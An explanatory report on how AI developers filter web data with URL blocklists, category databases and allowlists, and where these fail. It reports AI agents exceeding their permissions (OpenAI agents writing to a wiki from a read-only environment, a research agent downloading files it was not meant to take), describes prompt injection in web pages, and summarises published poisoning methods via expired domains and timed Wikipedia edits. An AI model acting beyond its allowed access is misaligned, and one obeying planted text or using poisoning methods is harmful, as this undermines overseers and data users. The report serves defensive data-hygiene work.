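# Web data for training AI models: what URL and category filters can and cannot keep out

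## How web pages reach a model in training, and what filters are for

Developers train large AI models on text and images, much of which come from the public web. The web also holds pornography, leaked personal details, malware and images that are illegal to possess, so developers filter web data before training on it. The simplest filter is a list of web addresses to exclude, often sorted into categories such as adult, gambling or phishing. Schools and libraries have long used such lists to limit what people can open in a browser, and AI developers have borrowed the method and, in some cases, the lists themselves.

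In this report, the host is the part of a web address (or URL) that names the site, such as en.wikipedia.org; its parent domain is wikipedia.org. A crawl is an automated download of many web pages, stored for later use. A training collection is the text or images, taken from crawls and other sources, on which a developer trains a model.

Web pages get into training by two routes. In bulk collection, a crawler downloads pages months or years before training, developers filter them, and the model learns from what is left. With live access, the model searches the web and opens pages during training.

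### Bulk collection

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Almost everyone else who discloses a source uses Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and provides the archive for free. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). The archive grows every month. A single two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

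The crawl engineer told Baack that Common Crawl's archive holds a "very, very small" part of the web, and its staff deny the common description of it as a copy of the internet. Common Crawl selects pages by giving each domain a link-based score called harmonic centrality. Every other domain that links directly to the scored domain adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, a domain three links away adds 1/3, and so on. The crawler is more likely to visit a high-scoring domain and to take more of its pages. Site owners can keep the crawler out with a robots.txt file, as the *New York Times* and Facebook do.

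None of this involves a judgement about what a page contains. The staff intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk pages, but otherwise they deliberately leave the content alone. The director argues that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in some country needs data that includes it, and that anyone who wants to change how a language model behaves should do it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion." This leaves the cleaning to whoever trains on the archive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that model builders rely on filtered versions such as C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb.

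A nurse might use a free blogging platform to post instructions for dressing a burn. A crawler fetches the page and stores its HTML. Later, a developer downloads the crawl and processes it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the processing steps for one well-known collection.

The first step uses only the URL. Software compares the domain with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, then scores the URL for suspect words, giving some more weight than others. This step could already remove the nurse's post, because the RefinedWeb team found popular blogging platforms on commonly used blocklists. If the post passes, a program extracts the main text and drops menus and advertisements. A classifier then discards pages that are not in English. At this stage 48% of the original pages are left, and the language filter accounts for most of the loss. Rules about length, symbols and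 repetition remove machine-made spam, which reduces the share to 23%. Finally, the pipeline removes near-copies of other pages and cuts any run of more than 50 tokens that also occurs elsewhere, leaving a little over a tenth of the crawl.

The model first processes the post during training. It predicts the text one token at a time, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the finished model keeps no copies of the pages, although researchers have found that models can memorise text, especially text that recurs often. Either way, nobody can delete the post from the model by looking up its address, so any filter on this route has to be applied before training.

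Later collections begin the same way. The pipeline in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text. For *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, the developers again started with a blocklist of adult sites, then extracted the text.

### Live access

The other way web pages reach a model is through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which happens in a later phase of training. The model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to a good grade more likely next time. If the task requires looking things up, the model needs a source to search. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) working with browsers and code environments. According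 to an OpenAI security engineer cited in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), training runs need many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which the runs take place.

Suppose the task is a question about burns. The model sends a query to a search tool, which returns a list of addresses with short extracts. It picks the nurse's post and requests it. The request goes from the developer's machines to the blogging platform's server, which sends back the current version of the post. The text goes into the model's working context. The model may follow a link in the post or search again before it writes an answer and the scorer grades it. Here the post matters more for its effect on the grade than as text to imitate.

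A developer can intervene at several points. The search tool can leave certain addresses out of its results. A proxy, a gateway program that all requests pass through, can block requests to certain addresses and hold a returned page until another program has checked it. It can also inspect what the model sends, for instance to see whether a request only asks for a page or submits a comment form. Bulk collection has no counterpart to this last check, because a crawler fetches the pages and the model isn't sending anything.

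The two routes also differ in when filtering happens. A developer with a stored crawl can run a better filter over it later, before training, and examine what got through. On the live route, the proxy decides whether to allow a page as the model requests it, and the page may have changed since someone categorized its host.

### Address filters and content filters

An address filter accepts or refuses a page based on its URL alone. A URL blocklist names the addresses or hosts to refuse, while an allowlist names the only ones to permit. A category filter refuses every address with a given label, such as adult or phishing. Another kind of address filter refuses URLs that contain banned words. A content filter examines the page or image itself. For text, this usually means a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a small model that sorts pages into acceptable and unacceptable. For images, it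 can mean hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

URL filters come first mainly because they need little computation. In Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, the compressed archive of raw pages takes up 84.78 tebibytes, while the index of their URLs takes up 0.22. A developer can therefore check every URL in the crawl by reading files almost 400 times smaller than the pages, without extracting any text. The RefinedWeb pipeline also applies its URL rules before any heavy computing.

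A second reason to filter by address is that a content filter can check only what has already been fetched. Someone who assembles an image collection from links has to download a picture before software can examine it, and if the picture is illegal to hold, the download is already a problem. When a model fetches pages live, a content filter can act on a page only after the request has reached the outside site, while an address filter can block the request before it is sent.

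Developers differ in how much they rely on URL filtering. The RefinedWeb team used it as its only measure against adult content. The team avoided machine-learned filters, except for language identification, because it feared they would add biases. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) treats domain and keyword blocking as a basic measure and adds classifiers for pornographic and toxic text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) accept that URL blocklists may work well against pornography, but point out that these lists do not directly address other kinds of toxic text common on the web.

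### What developers want to keep out

Much filtering has nothing to do with harm. Spam, error messages and duplicate text make for a worse model, and removing them accounts for a large part of the losses described above. The material that developers want to exclude for reasons of safety, law or honest measurement is more varied than the usual category labels suggest:

- Illegal images, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to hold in most countries. Brodsky, in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, recalls that Stanford researchers found thousands of verified or suspected instances in LAION-5B, a public image collection that had been circulating for years.
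- Sexual and violent material that is legal, together with hate speech. According to *WanJuan-CC*, pornography makes up a considerable proportion of Common Crawl and may lead a model to produce unsafe output.
- Hazardous technical knowledge, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer system. OpenAI gives hate speech, adult content, sites that aggregate personal information and spam as examples of what it filters out, and hazardous knowledge is not among them. The examples may not be exhaustive. This material is also awkward to separate, since some of it overlaps with ordinary chemistry, biology and computer science that developers want a model to learn.
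- Personal data. Sites that exist to collect people's details are one source, and a developer can list those. Names and addresses also turn up incidentally on all sorts of pages, which is why the WanJuan-CC team masks them in the text instead of relying on the address.
- Planted text. Data poisoning means planting material in a training collection in order to change what the model learns. A related trick, prompt injection, is text written so that a model will take it for an instruction. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files (files in which a site describes itself for AI systems) from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. On the live route the danger is more immediate. An agent may treat hidden instructions in a page as legitimate context, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI* explains, and it may have tools and passwords at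 hand when it does.
- Answers to test questions. A test measures ability only if the model has not already seen the answers. In Brodsky's interview the journalist Karen Hao doubts that developers can still guarantee the separation of test and training data. A model with live access could simply look an answer up.

Ordinary blocklists have no category for planted text or test answers. An attacker can plant text on any site they can edit or buy, and test answers may appear on a legitimate page about mathematics.

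### Two meanings of containment

Everything above concerns what reaches the model. When a developer says that a model's web access is contained, they may mean that harmful material cannot reach the model, or that the model cannot post on, damage or break into other people's sites. The two aims are easy to confuse because descriptions of either can mention the same proxy and the same list.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a training collection whose adult filter uses UT1, a set of blocklists that schools normally use to control internet access. These lists are meant to protect pupils, so their categories describe what a visitor will see on a site, not what a visitor could do to it. A wiki about programming would pass almost any category filter, even though visitors may be able to write on it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used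 German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents wrote on one in 2026 from an environment meant only for reading.

Keeping harmful pages from a model does not stop the model from harming outside systems, and protecting those systems does not keep harmful pages from the model. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced live web access in the training of its most advanced models with saved and indexed pages. The purpose was to let the models use web material "without risk of affecting external systems," according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. But a saved page of pornography, or one with planted instructions, has the same text as the original. A developer could also remove every harmful page from a model's view and still leave it able to attack a harmless site.

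How well URL and category filters keep material out depends a good deal on where that material is. When it sits on sites devoted to it, one entry in a list removes thousands of pages. Filtering is harder when the material is scattered across sites that developers want to keep. Filters are also limited in confining a model, because permission to reach a site may also allow the model to act there.

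## Building a URL and category blocklist

Most developers build a blocklist from existing lists. They choose the categories to exclude, download lists for them, convert the URLs in the lists and the crawl to the same format, and look for matches. They then check which entries remove the most pages, correct any that are wrong, and repeat this when a new version of a list comes out. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* covers most of these steps in detail, and later pipelines have borrowed from it.

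The nurse's blog helps to show what each step does. Suppose she also posts a recording of a talk she gave to a school class by webcam, at this invented address:

`HTTPS://www.Nurse-Ana.freeblog.example/Sex-Education-Webcam-Talk/`

The page is harmless, and a good filter would let it through.

### The UT1 list

The usual starting point is UT1, a set of blocklists used by schools and universities. Fabrice Prigent maintains it at the Université Toulouse 1 Capitole in France. The files work with squidGuard, a program used with a web proxy to block pages.

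People and programs both add entries to Université Toulouse 1's blocklist. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, which describes the OSCAR 22.01 collection, the programs use known indexes and search engines and explore addresses already on the list. Prigent, the maintainer, updates the list two or three times a week. In a README with counts from January 2020, the university attributes the adult list to a squidGuard robot, outside databases, his own additions and more than a dozen named contributors. The phishing list came from SURBL, a separate service.

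The list has grown quickly. In January 2020 the adult category held 1,996,149 domains and 68,212 individual page addresses. The OSCAR 22.01 team, working with a crawl from late 2021, counted about 3.7 million adult entries, and the RefinedWeb team had about 4.5 million in 2023. The download date therefore matters, because two developers who say they used UT1 may have used very different versions.

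According to the project's entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the lists have a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may use them with attribution, and anyone who distributes a modified version must do so on the same terms.

### Choosing categories

Many UT1 categories make sense only for a school or an office. They include lists of radio stations, online games, webmail services, advertising servers and sites that help people cheat in exams. Another covers redirectors, which let a pupil reach a blocked page through another site's address. One file, `liste_bu`, is an allowlist for French libraries.

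A developer who takes the whole package will therefore lose a lot of ordinary text, and this is easy to do by accident. OPNsense's *Setup Web Filtering*, a guide for firewall users, explains how to load UT1 into a web proxy. If the administrator leaves the categories field blank, the software downloads the full list. On such a network, the nurse's post could fail at the first step because UT1 has a category for blogs.

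The RefinedWeb team selected ten categories:

| UT1 category | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| adult | Sites ranging from eroticism to hard pornography | 4,516,478 |
| phishing | Phishing, malware and similar | 42,445 |
| dating | Dating sites | 3,829 |
| gambling | Online casinos | 1,365 |
| filehosting | Sites that host files, videos, pictures or music | 909 |
| ddos | Sites related to attacks that flood a server with traffic | 421 |
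| agressif | Hate, racism and similar | 390 |
| chat | Online chat sites | 244 |
| mixed adult | Sites with some adult content | 153 |
| arjel | French regulated gambling sites | 69 |

The filter has ten categories, but almost 99% of its entries are in the adult category, so in practice it mainly blocks pornography, along with a modest list of phishing sites. It has only 390 entries for hate speech, too few to be a safeguard against it across the entire web. UT1 also has categories for hacking and drugs, which the team did not select. File-hosting sites are on the list partly for reasons of quality, since they tend to contain little continuous text.

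The team used the same step to remove Wikipedia, arXiv, Reddit, GitHub and a dozen or so other domains that it considered good sources. Other developers often add these sources separately, and the team wanted to avoid duplicates. A developer who reports how many pages a URL filter removed should count these exclusions separately from those made for safety.

### Normalising the addresses

The same page's URL can be written in several ways, and an exact string comparison treats `WWW.Site.example/` and `site.example` as different. URLs in both the blocklist and the crawl therefore need the same normalization before they are compared.

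Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, describe a simple version. They built a search model that answers a query with the address of a web page, and they prepared its addresses by converting them to lower case and removing the `https://`, any leading `www.` and any slash at the end. The nurse's address becomes:

`nurse-ana.freeblog.example/sex-education-webcam-talk`

Converting the host to lower case is safe because host names are not case-sensitive. Converting the rest of the address is a little risky because some servers store different pages under `/Talk` and `/talk`. A thorough clean-up would also handle port numbers, encoded characters and domain names in non-Latin scripts, which have two written forms.

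Parameters, the part of an address after a question mark, are harder to handle. Some select a different page, and others only record where a visitor came from. The RefinedWeb paper reports many near-identical pages in Common Crawl whose addresses differed only in their parameters. If a blocklist contains one of these addresses in full, the same page can get through under another.

### Matching addresses

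The narrowest test matches the exact address. It suits a list such as URLhaus, which records individual addresses that distribute malware. UT1 also lists page addresses as well as domains, so a user can block the adult part of a large site and keep the rest. In practice, UT1 works mostly by domain, and page addresses made up about 3% of its adult list in January 2020.

A broader test compares only the host, in this case `nurse-ana.freeblog.example`. An even broader test also checks parent domains. The software removes the leftmost part of the name and looks up what remains, here `freeblog.example`, stopping before only the ending, `.example`, is left.

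Suppose UT1 lists `freeblog.example` as adult because the platform once hosted some pornographic blogs. The nurse's post passes the exact and host tests and fails the parent-domain test, so the filter blocks it along with every other blog on the platform. But without that test, the operator of a listed site could escape the filter by moving pages to a new subdomain.

Developers handle this differently. Xu and colleagues refused an address if either its host or any parent domain was on one of their chosen UT1 lists. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, a pipeline for filtering Common Crawl, reduce each address to its registered domain, the part that somebody has to buy, and look for exactly that name in UT1. This catches new subdomains of a listed site. But if UT1 lists a single pornographic blog, say `hotnights.freeblog.example`, a search for `freeblog.example` finds nothing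 and the blog gets through. (Some software treats each blog on a well-known platform as a registered domain of its own, which would avoid the problem.)

Gowtham and colleagues also don't make clear which UT1 categories they applied. In the main text they describe a filter for adult domains, but in the appendix they reject any domain that appears in one or more categories. Anyone reproducing the pipeline would need to know which filter they used, because UT1 includes categories besides adult content.

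### Banned words in the URL

No list contains every pornographic site, but many such sites advertise themselves in their addresses. The RefinedWeb team calls its test for this a URL score, although it works more like three separate rules. The software refuses an address if it finds

- at least one word from the first list anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word or broken up by punctuation,
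- at least one word from the second list standing as a whole word, or
- at least two words from a third list of milder terms.

The first rule is the most aggressive, because fraudulent sites may break up a telling word to get past filters. The team put only unmistakable terms on that list, such as "groupsex". It left out "ass", which would have removed pages about Massachusetts. The second list has words like "porn" and "orgy". The third has words like "sex", "webcam" and "escort", which are weak evidence on their own, so the rule requires two of them. This is meant to protect medical and legal pages.

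The team wrote these lists by reading through the data and compared them with pages that ToxicBERT, a classifier for toxic text, had flagged as extreme. So a content filter helped design the URL filter, even though the finished filter doesn't analyze page text.

Gowtham and colleagues use three similar rules, but two of the names have changed places:

| The filter refuses an address that contains | Name in RefinedWeb | Name in FLUX |
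|---|---|---|
| a banned string anywhere, even inside another word | strict | hard |
| a banned word standing on its own | hard | strict |
| two milder words | soft | soft |

The rules differ slightly. Gowtham and colleagues say their whole-word test searches the URL path, the part after the host, whereas the RefinedWeb example has the banned word in the host. Someone who copies a "strict" list from one pipeline into the other will get different results. A short string that is harmless as a whole-word rule can remove many innocent pages if the software also looks for it inside other words.

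In the FLUX pipeline, the UT1 lookup removed 12,057 pages. The word rules then removed another 343 by matching whole words, 2,545 by matching strings anywhere in the address, and 396 by matching pairs of milder words. The word rules account for about a fifth of the pages that the address filters removed.

However, these counts do not give a reliable removal rate. Gowtham and colleagues report that the UT1 lookup removed 16.8 million of about 425 billion input tokens, which they give as 0.26%, but the correct percentage for those counts is 0.004%. The percentages for the address filters would fit an input of about 6.4 billion tokens, so their rows in the table may come from a smaller sample than the others.

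The nurse's post fails here too, at least under the RefinedWeb rules, because its address contains both "sex" and "webcam". It would have passed if she had called it "Sex-Education-Talk".

### Inspecting and correcting the matches

The blocklist's 4.6 million entries are too many to check by hand, so RefinedWeb ran the list on a sample of 832 million pages and counted how many pages each entry matched. The list matched 6.04 million pages, or 0.73% of the sample. Some entries matched a single page, and one matched 79,000.

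The team then inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches. If each page counts towards one entry, 6.04 million matches allow at most about 1,500 such entries, which a few people could check within days. The team found blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them and took these off the list. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant portion of the pages the list had removed.

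This step would probably help the nurse. A whole blogging platform would come near the top of the count, and a reviewer who opened a few of its blogs would see that most had nothing to do with pornography. The reviewer could then replace the entry for `freeblog.example` with separate entries for the pornographic blogs. The post would still fail the word test, which needs its own inspection. Counting the pages removed by each word or pair of words would show whether "sex" with "webcam" mostly catches pornography or school talks.

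Reviewing only the blocklist entries that match the most pages will probably miss many wrong entries for smaller sites. The OSCAR 22.01 team read the first 100 French pages that UT1 had marked as adult and judged that 77 were explicit. Of the other 23, two came from LGBTQI+ sites. Most of the 23 were on sites that did not belong on the list, and the team suspects that their addresses used to belong to adult sites. The first 100 pages are not a random sample, so the true error rate could be rather different.

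Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a mistake. The OSCAR 22.01 team found 1,063 pages from tetu.com, a French LGBTQI+ site, marked as adult. That is over 3% of all the adult-marked pages in the French sample. A count by entry would show a reviewer this, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it as an error. Some of the 77 explicit pages were educational and well written, and the team thought they represented sexuality better than much of the web does.

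The OSCAR 22.01 pipeline makes blocklist errors easier to undo because it labels adult pages and keeps them in the collection, so each user can decide whether to drop them. A developer who deletes pages at the first step has to go back to the original crawl to recover them. Labeling works well for text that is legal to keep.

### Updating the list

Downloading a new version of the list can restore errors that a reviewer has already corrected, such as `freeblog.example` if it is still in UT1 next month. The usual remedy is to keep corrections in a separate file and apply them after every download. Users can also report errors upstream by email, as requested in the UT1 README, which notes that the list may contain mistakes.

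For live access, the proxy should fetch updates automatically, since phishing sites in particular come and go quickly. Filtering a stored crawl is harder because the list may have been downloaded on a different day from the crawl, and an address may have changed hands in between. A developer can at least apply the latest list to old crawls before each training run.

### Adding local rules

UT1 is weaker in some languages than in others. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, suspected that it covered Japanese sites poorly, so they wrote additional rules. After extracting the text and removing low-quality pages and duplicates, they blocked any host where more than 0.1% of the remaining pages mentioned a dating site by name, or more than 0.5% contained an expression from a hand-made list of unacceptable ones.

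These thresholds are strict, especially for small sites. A host with fewer than 200 pages goes on the list if a single page contains an unacceptable expression, and a host with fewer than 1,000 goes on it for one mention of a dating site. If the nurse wrote in Japanese and once warned her readers about a dating site, the filter could remove her entire blog. Okazaki and colleagues deliberately chose high recall (catching as many harmful pages as possible) over high precision (removing only harmful ones), and they acknowledge that their list includes many harmless sites.

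The host filter reduced the collection from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million, a loss of 6.7%. Some of that loss was unrelated to harm, because the filter also removed Wikipedia, which the team planned to add from another source, and all of 5ch.net, a Japanese message board.

This approach loses some of the main advantage of address filtering, because somebody has to process the pages before the list exists. The developer can then apply the list to the next crawl without processing its pages. The approach is probably the best option for a language or subject that public lists cover poorly, provided that someone who knows the language sets the thresholds.

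### Combining lists, and the missing CSAM check

Xu and colleagues screened the table of addresses that they released with their search model against URLhaus and five UT1 categories: adult, malware, phishing, stalkerware (software for spying on someone's phone) and crypto-jacking (sites that use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency). They also removed any address that contained an email address or a login credential, which catches some personal data without opening the page.

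The screening removed 5,310,702 of about 201 million addresses, or 2.6%, mostly because of the adult list. In a test of searches for a particular page, the model had ranked the right page first 59.6% of the time, and the screening would lower this to 58.7%.

The 2.6% is not directly comparable with RefinedWeb's 0.73%, because Xu and colleagues started with pages that people had clicked on in search results, while the RefinedWeb team started with crawled pages. In the French part of OSCAR 22.01, the adult list matched only 0.06% of pages. The source, the language, the categories and the list's age all affect such figures, so they are a poor guide to how much pornography a collection contains.

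Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for personal pages or check the table against lists of child sexual abuse material. Child-protection organisations share those lists through partnerships, so a developer cannot download them along with UT1. Blocking an adult category does not replace this check. A developer who wants the check has to arrange it with one of the organisations, and should do so before collecting any images.

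Another limitation is that the screening applied only to the released table, after the model had learned from the unscreened addresses. The model can't return a removed address, because it can only return addresses in the table. But anyone who reads that a developer "screened against UT1" should ask whether the developer screened the data before training or screened only the output.

### Commercial categories and uncategorised sites

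Companies also sell category databases, mainly to businesses that want to control their employees' browsing. A proxy looks up the address in the vendor's database and applies the customer's rules to the one or more labels it receives. Vendors typically assign labels using automatic classifiers, human reviewers and corrections from customers. They seldom publish enough detail for an outsider to judge how accurate a particular label is.

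Category definitions describe what a site is mainly about. Sophos, a security company, has a category called Dating/Personals that includes dating, matchmaking and escort services. A social network that some people use for dating belongs under Social Networking. Sophos's documentation also lists a Dating/Social Networking category, which covers dating and escort services as well as school reunions and pen pals. A developer who blocks this category to keep out escort advertisements will also lose the school reunions. Category names also differ between vendors, so developers need to read the definitions before choosing.

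Every such database is also missing some sites. The customer must choose whether the proxy allows or refuses them, and this setting may matter more than the choice of categories. If the proxy allows uncategorised sites, an attacker can register a new domain and use it before the vendor categorises it. If the proxy refuses them, the model loses small and new sites, most of which are harmless, and the loss is probably greater in languages that the vendor covers less well. As a compromise, the proxy can hold an uncategorised page until a content filter has checked it. On the live route this slows the model down but seems better than either extreme.

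UT1 is a plain blocklist, so any site that is not on it passes the filter. A developer who uses a list of this kind is in effect allowing every uncategorised site on the web, even without having considered how to treat them.

### Allowlists

An allowlist reverses that default, so a new malicious domain stays out until somebody approves it.

Some developers have built training collections this way. For ROOTS, a multilingual collection, people selected the sources by hand, and Okazaki and colleagues put the number of web domains at 539. The RefinedWeb team links this practice to concern that filters remove too much text by or about minorities. People who choose the sources can include communities that an automatic filter would treat unfairly.

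An allowlist limits the size of the dataset because no team can review more than a tiny fraction of the hosts in a single Common Crawl archive. RefinedWeb aimed for between three and six trillion tokens and ruled out hand selection for that reason. An allowlist is more practical when the model needs only a limited set of sites, such as the documentation for a few programming languages. An approved site can still contain unsuitable pages, particularly if visitors can post there.

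The nurse's post would fail an allowlist by default. No one would have had a reason to add her blog.

### The EU commitment on infringing sites

Developers who operate in the European Union may also have a copyright blocklist to apply. Those who sign the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to keeping their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The Code provides for a public EU web page with links to the official lists of these sites.

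The Code is voluntary, but it requires signatories of its copyright chapter to exclude listed infringing sites from their crawls. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and signing the Code is one way to show that they have one.

The commitment covers crawlers that a developer runs or has someone run on its behalf. It is less clear how it applies to a developer who downloads an archive that Common Crawl collected independently. Such a developer could still apply the official lists to the archive, using the same host and parent-domain tests as for UT1. The relevant lists are those current at the time of the crawl, so the crawler's operator needs to get them before starting and should keep a copy.

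## Why a page's address does not settle what it contains

A URL only identifies a place on the web, and whoever controls that place can put anything there. A blocklist of URLs therefore lets some harmful pages through and refuses some good ones. Updating the list fixes some of these errors, but others would remain even if every entry were correct, so it helps to know an error's cause before trying to fix it.

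### Sites missing from the list

A blocklist contains sites that somebody has already found. It probably won't include a harmful site that opened last week, has few visitors or uses a language the maintainers don't read.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe encountering the language problem while building a model for 34 European languages. They started with other teams' large web collections, including FineWeb2, and examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language. They found unsafe sites, unwanted sites and poor machine translations, and used their own lists alongside the public ones.

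New sites are harder to keep up with. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. *The Pravda network*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab and the Finnish company Check First, reports that the group spread to more countries and languages in Europe, Africa and Asia during 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) points out that even if a developer blocked every current Pravda site, new ones could appear the next day.

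There is also no agreed list of the Pravda network's current sites. Bergmanis and colleagues cite a count of more than 190 by VIGINUM, the French government agency that exposed the network in February 2024. A year later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The two may have counted differently, but developers who all say they block the network could be blocking different sites.

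An operator can look for gaps by running the list separately on each language in a crawl. If it matches far fewer pages in Latvian than in English, the more likely explanation is that the list covers Latvian poorly, though the Latvian web might be cleaner. A speaker of the language can find large unlisted sites by checking the most frequent domains. To find small ones, the operator has to sample the hosts that passed at random, preferably with extra weight on those that first appeared after the list's date.

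### Hosts that carry both good and bad pages

Most hosts that mix good and bad pages are sites where users post, such as blogging platforms, forums and file-sharing sites. The filter's operator has to either block the whole site and lose its good pages or permit it and let in the bad ones. A more accurate category label doesn't help, because no single label fits the whole site.

In October 2026, the 3D-modelling community Open3DLab complained about a crawler that it linked to the gaming platform Roblox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Roblox accused of downloading 145GB of 3D assets, including adult content*, the crawler read almost the entire catalogue of Open3DLab and its sister sites, 18,926 projects in 34 hours, and then downloaded 1,027 files from 712 of them. Of these files, 364 came from 224 projects on SmutBase, a sister site for adult content. Others came from projects marked as adult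 on SFMLab, a sister site that also hosts ordinary models.

An adult blocklist that included SmutBase would have stopped the adult projects from that site but missed those from SFMLab. Reports disagree on how many it would have missed. Tom's Hardware writes of "a further 345" adult projects from SFMLab, while TecnoAndroid's *Roblox, un crawler ha scaricato 145 GB di modelli 3D da Open3DLab* gives 345 as the total for both sites. Blocking SmutBase would have caught 39% of the adult projects on the first figure and 65% on the second. Blocking SFMLab as well would have caught the rest, but it would also have kept out the ordinary models on that site.

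Open3DLab took these figures from its own server logs. The crawler identified itself with a roblox.com email address, which Open3DLab traced to a researcher working on Roblox's 3D model. Open3DLab thinks the files were for training or evaluating AI, but admits it can't prove this. Roblox later acknowledged that an agent built by one of its researchers had taken some files by mistake. A spokesperson said the company had withdrawn the agent and had not used the data, according to TecnoAndroid. The case shows how adult material can be spread over a group of related sites. It is not evidence that an address filter failed, because it is not known what filters, if any, the crawler used.

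SFMLab had already marked the projects as adult, but a host-level filter doesn't use such marks. The crawler read the catalogue before downloading files, so its operator could have added a check for the mark between the two steps. Such a check works only on sites that have content labels and whose users apply them honestly.

Operators can usually tell that a permitted site mixes acceptable and unacceptable pages when a content classifier flags a few pages and passes the rest. On a blocked site, they can tell when a reviewer opens a handful of pages and finds that several are fine. User names in the addresses are another clue, and an operator can search for those without opening any pages.

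### Pages that change after somebody has checked them

Suppose the nurse from the earlier examples moves her blog to her own domain and later stops paying for it. Anyone can then buy the domain and publish there. The address keeps the health label it was given for her posts until the vendor of a category database checks the site again.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how far an attacker could exploit the fact that an address doesn't fix its content. They studied ten image collections that consist of web addresses, each with a caption or the name of the person shown. Storage costs, privacy or copyright often keep the maintainers of such collections from distributing the images. Users must therefore download each image from its original address, and whoever owns the domain at that moment decides what image they get.

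The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022 and treated a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. Six of the ten collections show the range:

| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
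| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten collections. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. Older collections are generally more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and by the day of its release an attacker could have bought the addresses of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

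To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one. Their server returned an error for every image and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on the altered collection. The model mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of trials.

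The researchers also looked for real attacks and found none. In CC-3M, one domain had both a new owner and changed images, but the owner was a domain squatter whose site returned an advertisement for every image request.

The second attack in the paper doesn't require a purchase. Many training collections include Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and publishes snapshots instead. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. The attacker could insert a false passage just before then, and the snapshot would still contain it even if an editor removed it from the live site soon afterwards.

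Carlini and colleagues estimated that about a third of reversions take more than an hour, and that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they say Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates. Still, the attack works on a site that almost any allowlist would include.

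After the researchers' warning, the keepers of six collections, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, published a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool to reject images whose hashes don't match. Three collections published after the warning, including RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

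Hashes stop the first attack completely, but they also reject many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes their hashes. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep these images, but an attacker could design a picture to match it. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

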